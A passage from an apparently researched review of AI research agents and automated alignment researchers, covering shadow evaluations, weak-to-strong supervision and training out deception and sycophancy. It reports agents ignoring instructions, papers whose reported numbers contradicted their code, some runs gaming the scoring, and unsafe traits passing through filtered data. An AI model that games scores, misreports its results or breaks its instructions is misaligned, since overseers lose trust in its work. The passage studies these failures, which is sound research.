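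Claude might have been recalling Mestre's drafts if they had somehow reached the model. Otherwise, his claim strengthens the evidence for the agents' judgment, because an expert had independently thought the same pattern worth studying. The Imperial team counted a match with its unpublished work in the co-scientist's favour for much the same reason. Yoon and colleagues use transcripts of the agents' work to show that Claude recognised the repeats by examining the DNA directly. The transcripts are good evidence of what the agent did, but they can't show everything in its training that might have prepared it to notice the pattern.

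### An unexpected answer in mathematics

Biological experiments are slow and expensive, so scientists can test only a few of the hypotheses a system produces. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts this with mathematics, where checking a candidate can take almost no time or money. A recent result about matrix multiplication shows what an AI system can do when its answer can be proved correct.

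Multiplying two very large n × n matrices (tables of numbers) takes roughly n^ω arithmetic operations with the best possible method. The textbook method takes about n³ operations, so ω is at most 3. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries. Decades of work had lowered the known upper limit to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI-generated proof showed the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. In October, OpenAI had published a method for multiplying n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 operations, a result that outside researchers have since reproved. In November, it added a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent. The exponent is also formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. For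 matrices with a million rows, and ignoring constant factors, n^2.25 is about a fifth of n^2.37 but 32 times n².

Mathematicians had posed the problem long before, and their question limited the answer to a number between 2 and about 2.37, but they had not listed likely values. A multiple-choice question based on experts' expectations could easily have included 2 and left out 9/4, and a system that was good only at choosing among expected answers would have failed. Recall is also unlikely, because the published consensus pointed to a different answer. Of these cases, this one is therefore the strongest evidence that an AI system generated a hypothesis.

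It is still unclear who first proposed 9/4 as a hypothesis. The number may have come from the calculations behind the October method, after which anyone might have wondered whether a better method existed. The proof does not show whether a person or a model first suspected that none did. However, the AI did generate the proof that no better method exists, and the literature contained no such proof.

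### The missing failures

People usually write a case report when a system seems to have succeeded, and rarely when it fails. Suppose 100 laboratories each ask a system one question, and it has a 5% chance of matching the right answer by luck. About five laboratories will see a match, and the chance that at least one does is more than 99%. Each of these laboratories could publish an accurate and impressive report, and readers would not learn about the rest. Zitnik describes the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal", even though laboratories have confirmed several AI findings.

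Failures can also go unrecorded within a successful case. The experts left 25 of the 30 leukaemia proposals and 12 of the 15 liver proposals untested. Anthropic's agents wrote 20 reports, but the debate has been about one. Costa's question about conjugation came before the famous one about cf-PICIs, but the five hypotheses generated in response attracted far less attention because nobody could check them quickly.

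Even when attempts are counted honestly, one attempt is too few to estimate a success rate well. If it succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

Penadés's use of an unpublished result could become a much better test if many laboratories took part. Suppose 20 of them registered a question before running the system, and people who did not know the answers wrote the questions and chose the background papers. If the system's hypotheses matched the laboratories' results in eight cases, that would put the success rate between about 19% and 64%. To tell whether each of the 12 misses was a failure of generation or of selection, the laboratories would also need to save every hypothesis the system produced, as Brunnsåker and colleagues already do in a database.

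## Whole papers written by agents and graded by experts

Some evaluations set an agent's assignment in advance and judge whatever paper it hands in, so failures count as well as successes. A whole paper also shows what happens to a hypothesis after the agent proposes it, because the agent has to choose which idea to test, design the test and decide what to do if the idea fails.

### Acceptance by peer review

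In 2025, the developers of AI-Scientist-v2 submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, with the organisers' permission. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers then withdrew it, as agreed. According to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, people gave the system only a general topic. It then surveyed the literature, proposed and filtered hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote the paper in 15 hours, for about $140. Jeff Clune, one of the developers, thought some of its ideas were truly creative but the papers only "okay".

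The workshop was not very selective. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist who did not take part, put its acceptance rate at 70%. If each of three papers has a 70% chance of acceptance, there is a 97% chance that at least one will get in.

Zochi, a system built by Intology, had a paper accepted in the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that people helped to prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and answered the reviewers. This help doesn't mean that people supplied the idea, but the reviewers couldn't tell, because they would have read the same text whether an agent started from one sentence, a person gave it the hypothesis, or someone picked the best of 50 runs.

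A finished paper can also hide why an agent made its choices. *The more you automate, the less you see*, a study of automated research systems, tested how AI-Scientist-v2 chooses among datasets of five difficulty levels. The system chose evenly across the levels until the researchers showed it the best published results, then strongly favoured the easier datasets. A reviewer would see a reasonable-looking dataset but not why the system chose it.

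Reviewers often disagree with one another too. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

Undisclosed rejections distort this record, as unreported failures distort case reports. Agents can write papers for little money, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting that its developers submitted only one paper to the ALIFE 2026 conference, which accepted it. But the accepted paper extended an existing method for training neural networks, and people thoroughly checked and edited it, so its acceptance is weak evidence that the system can find its own hypotheses.

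### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues propose an alternative they call a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a high-quality unpublished paper, does its own research and writes its own paper. The original authors grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Because the original paper is unpublished, the agent can't recall or look up its findings. The original authors have spent months on the question, so they can judge the agent's work in more detail than most reviewers could.

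The researchers ran two of these evaluations, using papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The question in one paper was whether researchers can break a language model's persona down into traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The goal of the other was a detector that warns when new data makes TabPFN, or a similar model that makes predictions from tables of data, substantially less accurate.

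The questions contained no hints about promising paths, but they still narrowed the search. The persona question specified changes to the weights, which ruled out the rival approach of adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs. The detector question listed four useful properties of the models and warned that a detector that ignored them would be "leaving signal on the table". On the scale of help used for Semmelweis's problem, both fall between a bare question and a research direction.

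Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent framework. It had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 in credits for calls to the model and further credits for computing. It could also search the web and send drafts to several AI reviewers. The original authors gave the finished papers these scores:

| Criterion | Persona paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
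| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |

The persona paper scored highest on originality. Its reviewer, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, thought the approach and results seemed new but called the experimental choices "bizarre". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the detector paper, objected to its central argument, in which the agent concluded that no signal inside the model could help because the few it had tried didn't work.

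The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired most technical faults without help, and both reviewers were impressed by their literature reviews. The team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs, according to its essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, and identified five ways in which the agents failed:

1. They had poor judgment about what a publishable paper requires, and relied on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets.
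2. They responded uncreatively to flaws in their research design, usually by adding caveats or narrowing their claims.
3. They backtracked ineffectively, rerunning individual experiments but never restarting the project.
4. They managed their resources poorly, finishing with more than half of their model credits unspent.
5. They stopped following instructions, including rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

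### How the agents ran out of ideas

Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. This is good evidence that the agents could generate what an expert would try first, but an expert's early approaches may fail. Nguyen wrote that, in his experience, the internal signals the detector agent tried don't work. A system can therefore match an expert's first ideas and still have no good hypothesis in its pool.

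The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then drafted a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist, and put the draft through ten rounds of AI review, each ending in "Weak Reject". If Nguyen is right about the signals, the agent was right to drop them, even though its tests were weak. Its mistakes were to generalise from a few failures and to stop looking for other approaches, so this run looks mostly like a failure to generate hypotheses after a promising start.

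The persona agent failed differently. It planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but when a quick test of one gave some positive results, it dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. This was a failure of selection, because the agent already had the candidates and chose one with hardly any evidence.

It also tried to show that training a trait would affect untrained behaviours, but dropped the claim after an early test found no effect. Africa blamed the small training datasets for much of the agent's failure to produce harmful behaviour, which is difficult to elicit even in good conditions. A better experiment might have supported the claim, so the fault here was probably in the test.

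The equation for success counts testing as part of selection because an agent uses the results to choose. But even a good selector can't make up for a test that rejects good ideas. Suppose an agent's pool contains a good idea 80% of the time, its experiment detects the idea's merit 30% of the time, and the agent then chooses correctly 90% of the time. It succeeds in 22% of projects (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9). An experiment that detects merit 80% of the time would raise this to 58% with the same ideas. Weak tests were especially harmful in the shadow evaluations because the agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses and so discarded those first.

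Neither agent recovered well from these early rejections. Africa observed that the persona agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, so a lack of criticism doesn't explain this. But a reviewer can identify a flaw without suggesting what to try instead. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* similarly argues that built-in critics can reorder the ideas a model has produced but don't make unusual ideas more likely. It also suggests that models may backtrack poorly because scientists rarely publish their abandoned attempts, which leaves models few examples of how to recover from one.

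The logs leave it unclear whether the agents were unable to think of new directions or just didn't try. They could start subagents with no memory of the failed approaches, but they rarely used them to start over. The persona agent did spend nine hours of its extra day testing a new method, which failed decisively. Some of Kirgis's coauthors suspect the agents lacked creativity, while others think they became locked into their early conclusions.

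Researchers could investigate this by stopping a run when its last hypothesis fails and asking 20 fresh copies of the agent for new directions. The original authors could then rate those ideas alongside human ones without knowing which were which. If the copies produced good ideas, the original agent had probably just stopped looking; otherwise, the model probably couldn't produce them.

### The repeat and its limits

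To check whether OpenClaw had caused the failure, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent spent longer trying different hypotheses and used a real dataset in which conditions had changed. But it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, and most of the money was gone before it began a larger test of one candidate. Kirgis and colleagues say that it too reported a negative finding and made no novel contribution, but they give no scores from the original authors for this paper. The repeat makes OpenClaw a less likely explanation, although this agent failed somewhat differently, by leaving too little money for testing rather than abandoning the search early.

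The sample is only two papers, and two failures in two attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 84% (95% confidence interval). The logs give a lot of detail about why these runs failed, but they can't show how often agents would fail on other questions. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, and the original authors had months.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own approaches to the questions. In a side comment that he said he wouldn't include in a review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a standard that an outside reviewer would not have applied. But many of the criticisms don't depend on a preferred approach, and the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance either. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting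 that runaway AI progress is imminent, which could have influenced the study's design or their reading of the logs.

The task may have encouraged negative results, because the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Kirgis and colleagues plan to study more papers with models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, but have not yet published results.

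They also describe concurrent work by Ahmed and colleagues, who had agents write full papers in the natural sciences and asked experts to compare each with an original. The originals were already public, so the agents might have known the answers. The experts had not written the originals, so they were less attached to a particular approach but probably less familiar with the exact question.

### Newer agents with a supplied direction

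*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on more questions. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and specified what a successful paper would have to achieve. Nine agents attempted each follow-up. The scientists chose the direction, but the agents had to develop a method or, in about half the tasks, work out which experiment would answer the question.

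None of the 135 papers met every condition. GPT-6 Astra came closest, meeting 84% of the criteria specific to each direction, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 80%. The work in 114 papers failed an integrity check, most often because the paper didn't match its code or the reported numbers contradicted the evidence.

The headline result of zero is partly due to strict grading. One inadequate log could fail a paper, and 128 papers lacked adequate files or records, while 83 missed scientific targets. GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, although it used the scientists' criteria.

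Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found insufficient backtracking in 34. In these runs, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement, but documented the shortfall or accepted a weaker solution. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, found that its method missed a target for learning from limited data and did worse than the baseline on three new materials. After substantial attempts to improve the method, it wrote the paper instead of trying another approach. The shadow evaluations therefore weren't unusual in this respect. An agent that is given a research direction still has to generate hypotheses, because if its method fails, it must think of another.

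### Agents that already know the answer

If weak testing is part of the problem, an agent may fail even when it already has the right idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports evidence of this from an evaluation by the research organisation Epoch AI. Agents had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a language model. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. An automatic score measured the improvement, so an agent could succeed with a method completely different from SDPO.

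GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Sol's best method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and appeared to copy earlier techniques. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

Two newer models showed signs of having memorised the paper. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt SDPO and got the highest score, though still below the original. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments, rejecting a working hypothesis that contamination had effectively supplied. This is stronger evidence of a testing problem than the persona run, where nobody knows whether the abandoned claim was true. But it is only one technique, and the agent may have made a coding error rather than misjudged the results.

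### Agents that choose their own question

In all these expert-graded evaluations, people supplied the research question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that received only one or two sentences setting the research area, chose its own questions and completed five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, with low marks for novelty and generality. No one had calibrated these reviewers against human decisions. Even the small amount of human input mattered, because the kind of research changed with the sentences that set the area.

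A much larger experiment had similar results. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a project in which agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work over 12 weeks. People chose the research topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents reliably found mistakes when they ran the code, but produced few new ideas.

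Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI proposals with published work by a leading political scientist, separating the choice of question from the design of the study. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Their success at design is compatible with the poor experiments in the shadow evaluations, because a proposal is written before the study produces any results. The shadow agents also wrote sensible plans, and they made their worst decisions after the first results.

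## Experiments with automated alignment researchers

In 2026, Anthropic researchers ran two studies of automated alignment researchers (AARs), agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments. Both studies compared agents that were given a research direction by people with agents that had to find their own. The directions helped a lot in the first study but made no difference in the second.

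Both studies use outcome-gradable tasks, in which an automatic score measures success. An agent that gets a score for every attempt can easily pick the best one, so as long as the score measures the right thing, the two studies mainly test coverage. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no such score and had to judge for themselves which ideas to keep.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

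In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. In the main task, a model had to judge which of two chat replies was better. The teacher labelled the training examples, often wrongly, and the agents had to find a training method that overcame its mistakes.

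The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% after training on the teacher's labels has a PGR of (65 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is only as accurate as its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling.

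Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000. With the accuracies in the example, these PGRs correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%.

The researchers were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones, so this comparison doesn't measure human ideas against machine ideas. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents use the test data to choose between methods, so part of the 0.97 may come from fitting those examples.

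Tests on other data suggest the gain partly generalized. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, the latter still double the human baseline. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

Many of the agents' methods combined familiar techniques in new ways. One, with a PGR of 0.93, combined a probe that reads a model's internal representations with a search that makes small random changes to the model and keeps moving in the directions that help. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, corrected the labels using the strong model's own leanings, trained the student on the result and repeated the process. Wen and colleagues say the agents succeeded with many approaches that the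 researchers had expected to fail. If people had ruled out those approaches beforehand, they would have reduced the agents' coverage.

Wen and colleagues tried the second of these methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that they measured the large model's preferences too crudely, from a single choice between A and B, and they tested only one idea. But they also observed that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they were given. A high score on a small model is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a large one.

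### What loose directions added

The study mainly compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent in the directed team received a different research direction, while those in the undirected team received none. The directions were short and deliberately vague. One was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to think about reweighting the training data. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes a third, "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation". Unsupervised elicitation means drawing out what a model knows without giving it labels.

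The directed team improved faster and finished with a higher PGR, 0.97. Anthropic reports that the undirected team reached almost three times the human baseline of 0.23, which would be just under 0.69. The undirected team therefore gained up to 0.46 over the baseline, while the directed team gained 0.74, at least 0.28 more. Since both teams could have every attempt scored, the extra gain probably came from better coverage.

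In terms of Semmelweis's problem, the undirected agents had little more than the question and working code for the human-tuned methods, but they still generated methods that easily beat those baselines. The directed agents also had a research direction and had to develop it into a concrete method. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, points out that people had created some of the diversity. He thinks the real question is when machines will be able to propose their own research directions effectively.

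Wen and colleagues measured that diversity with Shannon entropy. Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven method families, such as self-training (in which a model learns from its own answers), ensembles and data filtering. At each step, the researchers calculated

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the active agents working in family i. If nine agents work in nine different families, every share is 1/9 and H is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If seven work on self-training and two on ensembles, H is −(7/9 × log₂ 7/9 + 2/9 × log₂ 2/9), or about 0.76 bits. If all nine work in one family, H is zero.

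The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few families, particularly self-training, and their entropy fell quickly, while the directed agents stayed spread out. The researchers created some of this difference at the start by assigning different directions. The more important result is that the difference lasted even though the agents could read one another's findings and copy one another's code. However, entropy doesn't measure variety within a family, so a team that tried nine very different kinds of self-training would score zero.

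### Breadth without a person's directions

During development, the researchers also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance for the agents to carry out. The agents made much less progress this way than with loose directions. The pool was heavily skewed towards a few approaches, such as self-training, and extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate only partly corrected this. Many of the ideas also sounded principled but didn't work. Agents with a loose direction could change course after a bad early result, while those committed to a list kept spending computing time on the list. Wen and colleagues report this pattern across development runs but did not confirm it at full scale.

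Although the list failed, agents may not need people to make them explore different ideas. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repeatedly propose, test and revise solutions. Runs of the same agent on the same task tended to settle into different groups of similar solutions, which the researchers call idea basins, and then mostly refined what they had. To get an agent out of its basin, the researchers periodically made four copies of it. Each copy kept the files the agent had produced but not the conversation that led to them. After a fixed period, only the highest-scoring copy continued.

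On 13 long research and engineering tasks, this procedure averaged a normalised score of 0.78. A single long run scored 0.47, and the best of four shorter runs scored 0.54 with the same computing budget. On the 11 tasks where Cai and colleagues tested the two parts separately, clearing the conversation raised the score from 0.45 to 0.55, making copies raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. Nobody suggested a direction to the copies. Part of an agent's narrowness therefore seems to come from its own earlier reasoning, which a developer can delete. None of the 13 tasks was an alignment problem, though.

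In the same study, eight identical runs on one programming task finished with scores from 68.3 to 100.0, and the gaps persisted after much more computing. This is a reason for caution about the April comparison, which had only one team of each kind. Pooling nine agents should even out some of the luck, but Wen and colleagues would need several teams of each kind to show how much of the difference the directions caused.

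### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner moved to problems that many people had already studied. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals).

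In each run, four agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of published methods. Five other agents, the AARs, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The AARs also had a briefing that defined the failure, named the benchmarks and gave a one-line hint on how to improve the score on each. Even the AARs without a human research direction therefore had a well-defined problem and a lot of help.

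For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. Shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 give (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2)^(1/3) = 0.43. If a method fails to improve one benchmark, its overall score is zero, even if it improves all the others. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities.

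The agents improved the score on all ten failures. For each failure, their top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for wider testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also tried a harder case, in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5's result is better than that of the April study's attempt at production scale, perhaps because Sonnet 5 tested its ideas on the large model from the start. But the 65% comes from the same audit whose score Sonnet 5 was trying to raise, and it covers only the ten failures.

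In both studies some runs gamed the scoring, and the researchers excluded the cases they caught.

### Agents against 28 researchers

For a human comparison, Chen and colleagues collected ideas for seven of the ten failures, 30 in total, from 28 researchers. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had published on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to write a detailed proposal, which the study's team then carried out.

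The agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven failures, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human proposals closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The researchers could not test their ideas and revise them, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 methods, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also inflates the result. If all 150 methods truly closed 50% of the gap and the measurements had a standard deviation of five points, the highest score would be about 63% on average. The success on unseen benchmarks shows that noise can't account for all of the agents' gains, but it doesn't show how far ahead of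 the researchers they were.

The scoring rule also disadvantaged anyone with a single attempt. A proposal that works on three benchmarks and fails on the fourth scores zero, and only someone who sees the results can repair it. An agent that got a zero could find out which benchmark was responsible and try again half an hour later. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact.

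The experiment therefore shows that many attempts with feedback beat a few careful attempts without it, but not whose first ideas are better. A fairer test of first ideas would compare each human proposal with an agent's first proposal, made before any scores came back. Letting the human researchers revise their ideas as often as the agents did would test the whole process.

### Starting from a human idea

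Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs with one of the same human proposals each and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents given a proposal had to implement it faithfully, measure it and then improve it. They could add other ideas, and could abandon the proposal after a fair trial if something else clearly worked better. Both groups reached similar scores.

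In this comparison, all five agents in a run received the same idea, which could do little to make the team more varied. A smaller experiment on jailbreaks compared seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents shared one, and seven in which each agent received a different one. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the differences between the three groups were within the margin of error.

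The five different ideas made the teams' methods more varied at first. Entropy across eight families of methods started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared an idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits. The researchers calculated entropy over 11 methods at a time, and it is about 0.4 bits when ten of the 11 belong to the same family.

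The agents usually converged on the dominant approach in the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on work from 2023. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation. The agents did respond to results, and for two failures they switched approach midway when a different one scored better. But choosing a well-known approach from a survey is closer to selection than to generation, and most of what the agents generated was detail within that approach.

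On deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea both involved training the model to give the same answer under pressure as in a neutral setting. The human proposal concentrated the training on questions where the model gave in to pressure. The agent's method used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model had to learn to react to the falsehood and not to the pressure. This similarity may explain why a human idea added so little as a starting point, since the agents could arrive at much the same idea through the survey.

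The direction of research still seems to matter, even though human ideas gave no benefit. In another experiment on sycophancy, agents restricted to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, closed at most 4.5% of the gap, although they could construct any training examples. Allowing one more kind of training objective raised this to 18.7%, and agents with no restriction reached 26.4%. There was only one run of each kind, but a nearly sixfold difference is hard to dismiss. A bad direction would have severely limited the agents, but they found a good one without human guidance.

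### Filtering for novelty

Because the agents relied on familiar methods, Chen and colleagues tested whether they could produce less familiar ones. For sycophancy and power seeking, they repeated the search with one change. Claude Sonnet 5 searched the literature and rated how surprising each proposal was from 1 to 100, and only those above 60 could go ahead. On this scale, 21 to 40 means an obvious combination of standard techniques, and 61 to 80 means one that most researchers would not think to try. An agent whose proposal failed could submit another, with no limit on attempts.

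| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Novelty of the agents' winning method, no filter | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of the agents' winning method, with filter | 64 | 66 |
| Benchmark score with the filter | Higher | About the same |
| Safety in a separate audit with the filter | Worse | Much better |

The separate audit used Petri, a tool in which one model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour in another. For sycophancy, the novel method did better on the benchmarks the agents were optimising but was barely safer than the untrained model in the audit. For power seeking, it was far safer than the ordinary winner. There was only one search for each failure, so it is impossible to tell whether novelty caused either result.

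When the filter rejected the agents' familiar first choices, they proposed ideas they would otherwise rarely have reached, which shows that they can propose a wider range of methods than they usually do. It is less certain how novel these ideas were. Claude Sonnet 5 was both the filter and one of the three Claude models that rated novelty, so part of the increase in the ratings came from using the same model for both. No human expert had confirmed the ratings, and LLM judges have often disagreed with experts about novelty.

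In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) also used an LLM judge to compare hypotheses from different systems. Their system, Mechanist, proposes and tests explanations of how AI models work, drawing on a graph of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms and a database of 43 million papers from many fields. The researchers gave Mechanist, Claude Code and the AI Scientist the same requests in four areas. The safety request was "Improve the safety of LLMs from a mechanistic interpretability perspective", which gives a broad direction but no specific problem. All three systems ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and wrote ten hypotheses per area. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the hypotheses for novelty, impact and testability, and rated Mechanist's highest overall.

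Because all three systems use the same model, the comparison is a good test of what the surrounding software and literature add. It can't show whether the hypotheses are true, because the judge scored them before anyone ran an experiment. Wang and colleagues used human experts only to assess how well the systems reproduced published results.

They also found that Mechanist's hypotheses were less varied without the graph of studies. They measured variety as the average distance of the hypotheses' embeddings from their common centre. This measure can detect a narrow range of topics but not repetition, because 14 hypotheses copied ten times would score the same as the original 14.

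One of Mechanist's own case studies tested a safety hypothesis. The system trained a teacher model to behave unsafely in a chemistry laboratory, kept only the answers that a filter judged safe, and trained a student model on them. The student then gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of laboratory questions with images, compared with 18.3% for a student of an ordinary teacher. Earlier researchers had shown that harmless-looking data can pass on a model's traits. Mechanist extended this finding by looking for the effect in data that appeared to teach safe behavior, and in questions with images.

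### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The April and August studies differ in almost everything that could affect the value of a human direction:

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Problem | Weak-to-strong supervision | Ten well-studied failures |
| What people supplied | A different loose direction for each agent | A detailed proposal, usually one for the whole team |
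| Earlier work available | Code for the human-tuned methods | A survey of published methods |
| Teams compared | One of each kind | 30 of each kind, and seven of each kind on jailbreaks |
| Variety over time | Lasted in the directed team | Disappeared within about 20 methods |
| Effect on the score | Large gain | No gain |

The form of the help may explain much of the disagreement. An agent given a loose direction has an area to explore and must find its own method there. An agent given a detailed proposal has one method to try, and after that nothing keeps it from switching to the methods at the top of the leaderboard, as the others do. Specific ideas also did badly in the April study. Those ideas came from Claude rather than from experts, but neither study found that detailed ideas helped.

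The shared survey probably reduced the value of human ideas as well. Chen and colleagues state that their comparison tests only whether a person or the agent should choose the starting point, not whether human ideas help, because both groups of agents had read the same literature, which is full of human ideas. In a sycophancy trial without internet access, agents with a survey closed 29.4% of the gap and agents without one closed 20.7%, which is some evidence that the survey mattered. But each figure comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues warn that repeated runs can differ by more than this.

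Some problems may reward variety more than others. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for managing research ideas, argues from a theoretical analysis that breadth is most valuable when a task has many plausible directions but only a few competitive ones. If half of all directions are good, a team that picks at random raises its chance of including a good one from 88% to almost 100% by trying nine directions instead of three. If only one in ten is good, the chance rises from 27% to 61%.

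This would fit the August study, where the literature already suggested a workable approach for most failures and the agents lost little by converging on it. It fits the April study less well, because five of the agents' methods there, based on quite different principles, had PGRs between 0.62 and 0.93. Directions that beat the human baseline were therefore not rare, though directions that could reach 0.9 may have been.

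Chen and colleagues found no link between how broadly their agents explored and how well they did. They call the first quarter of a run the exploratory phase and report that the agents usually reached about 80% of their final score during it. This is weak evidence that exploring helps, because almost any search makes its largest gains early, and variety declined only slightly after that phase.

The newer model may need less help. Nobody has run Opus 4.6 on the August tasks or Opus 4.8 on the April one, so the effect of the model can't be separated from the other effects. The April result could also still be due to chance, for the reason that Cai and colleagues' eight runs illustrate.

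### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could separate these explanations by using one model on both problems and changing only what each agent receives at the start:

| Team | What each agent receives |
|---|---|
| No direction | The problem and the score |
| Human directions | A different loose direction from an expert |
| Model directions | A different loose direction that the model itself proposed |
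| Random directions | A method family drawn at random from a textbook list |
| Human proposals | A different detailed proposal from an expert |

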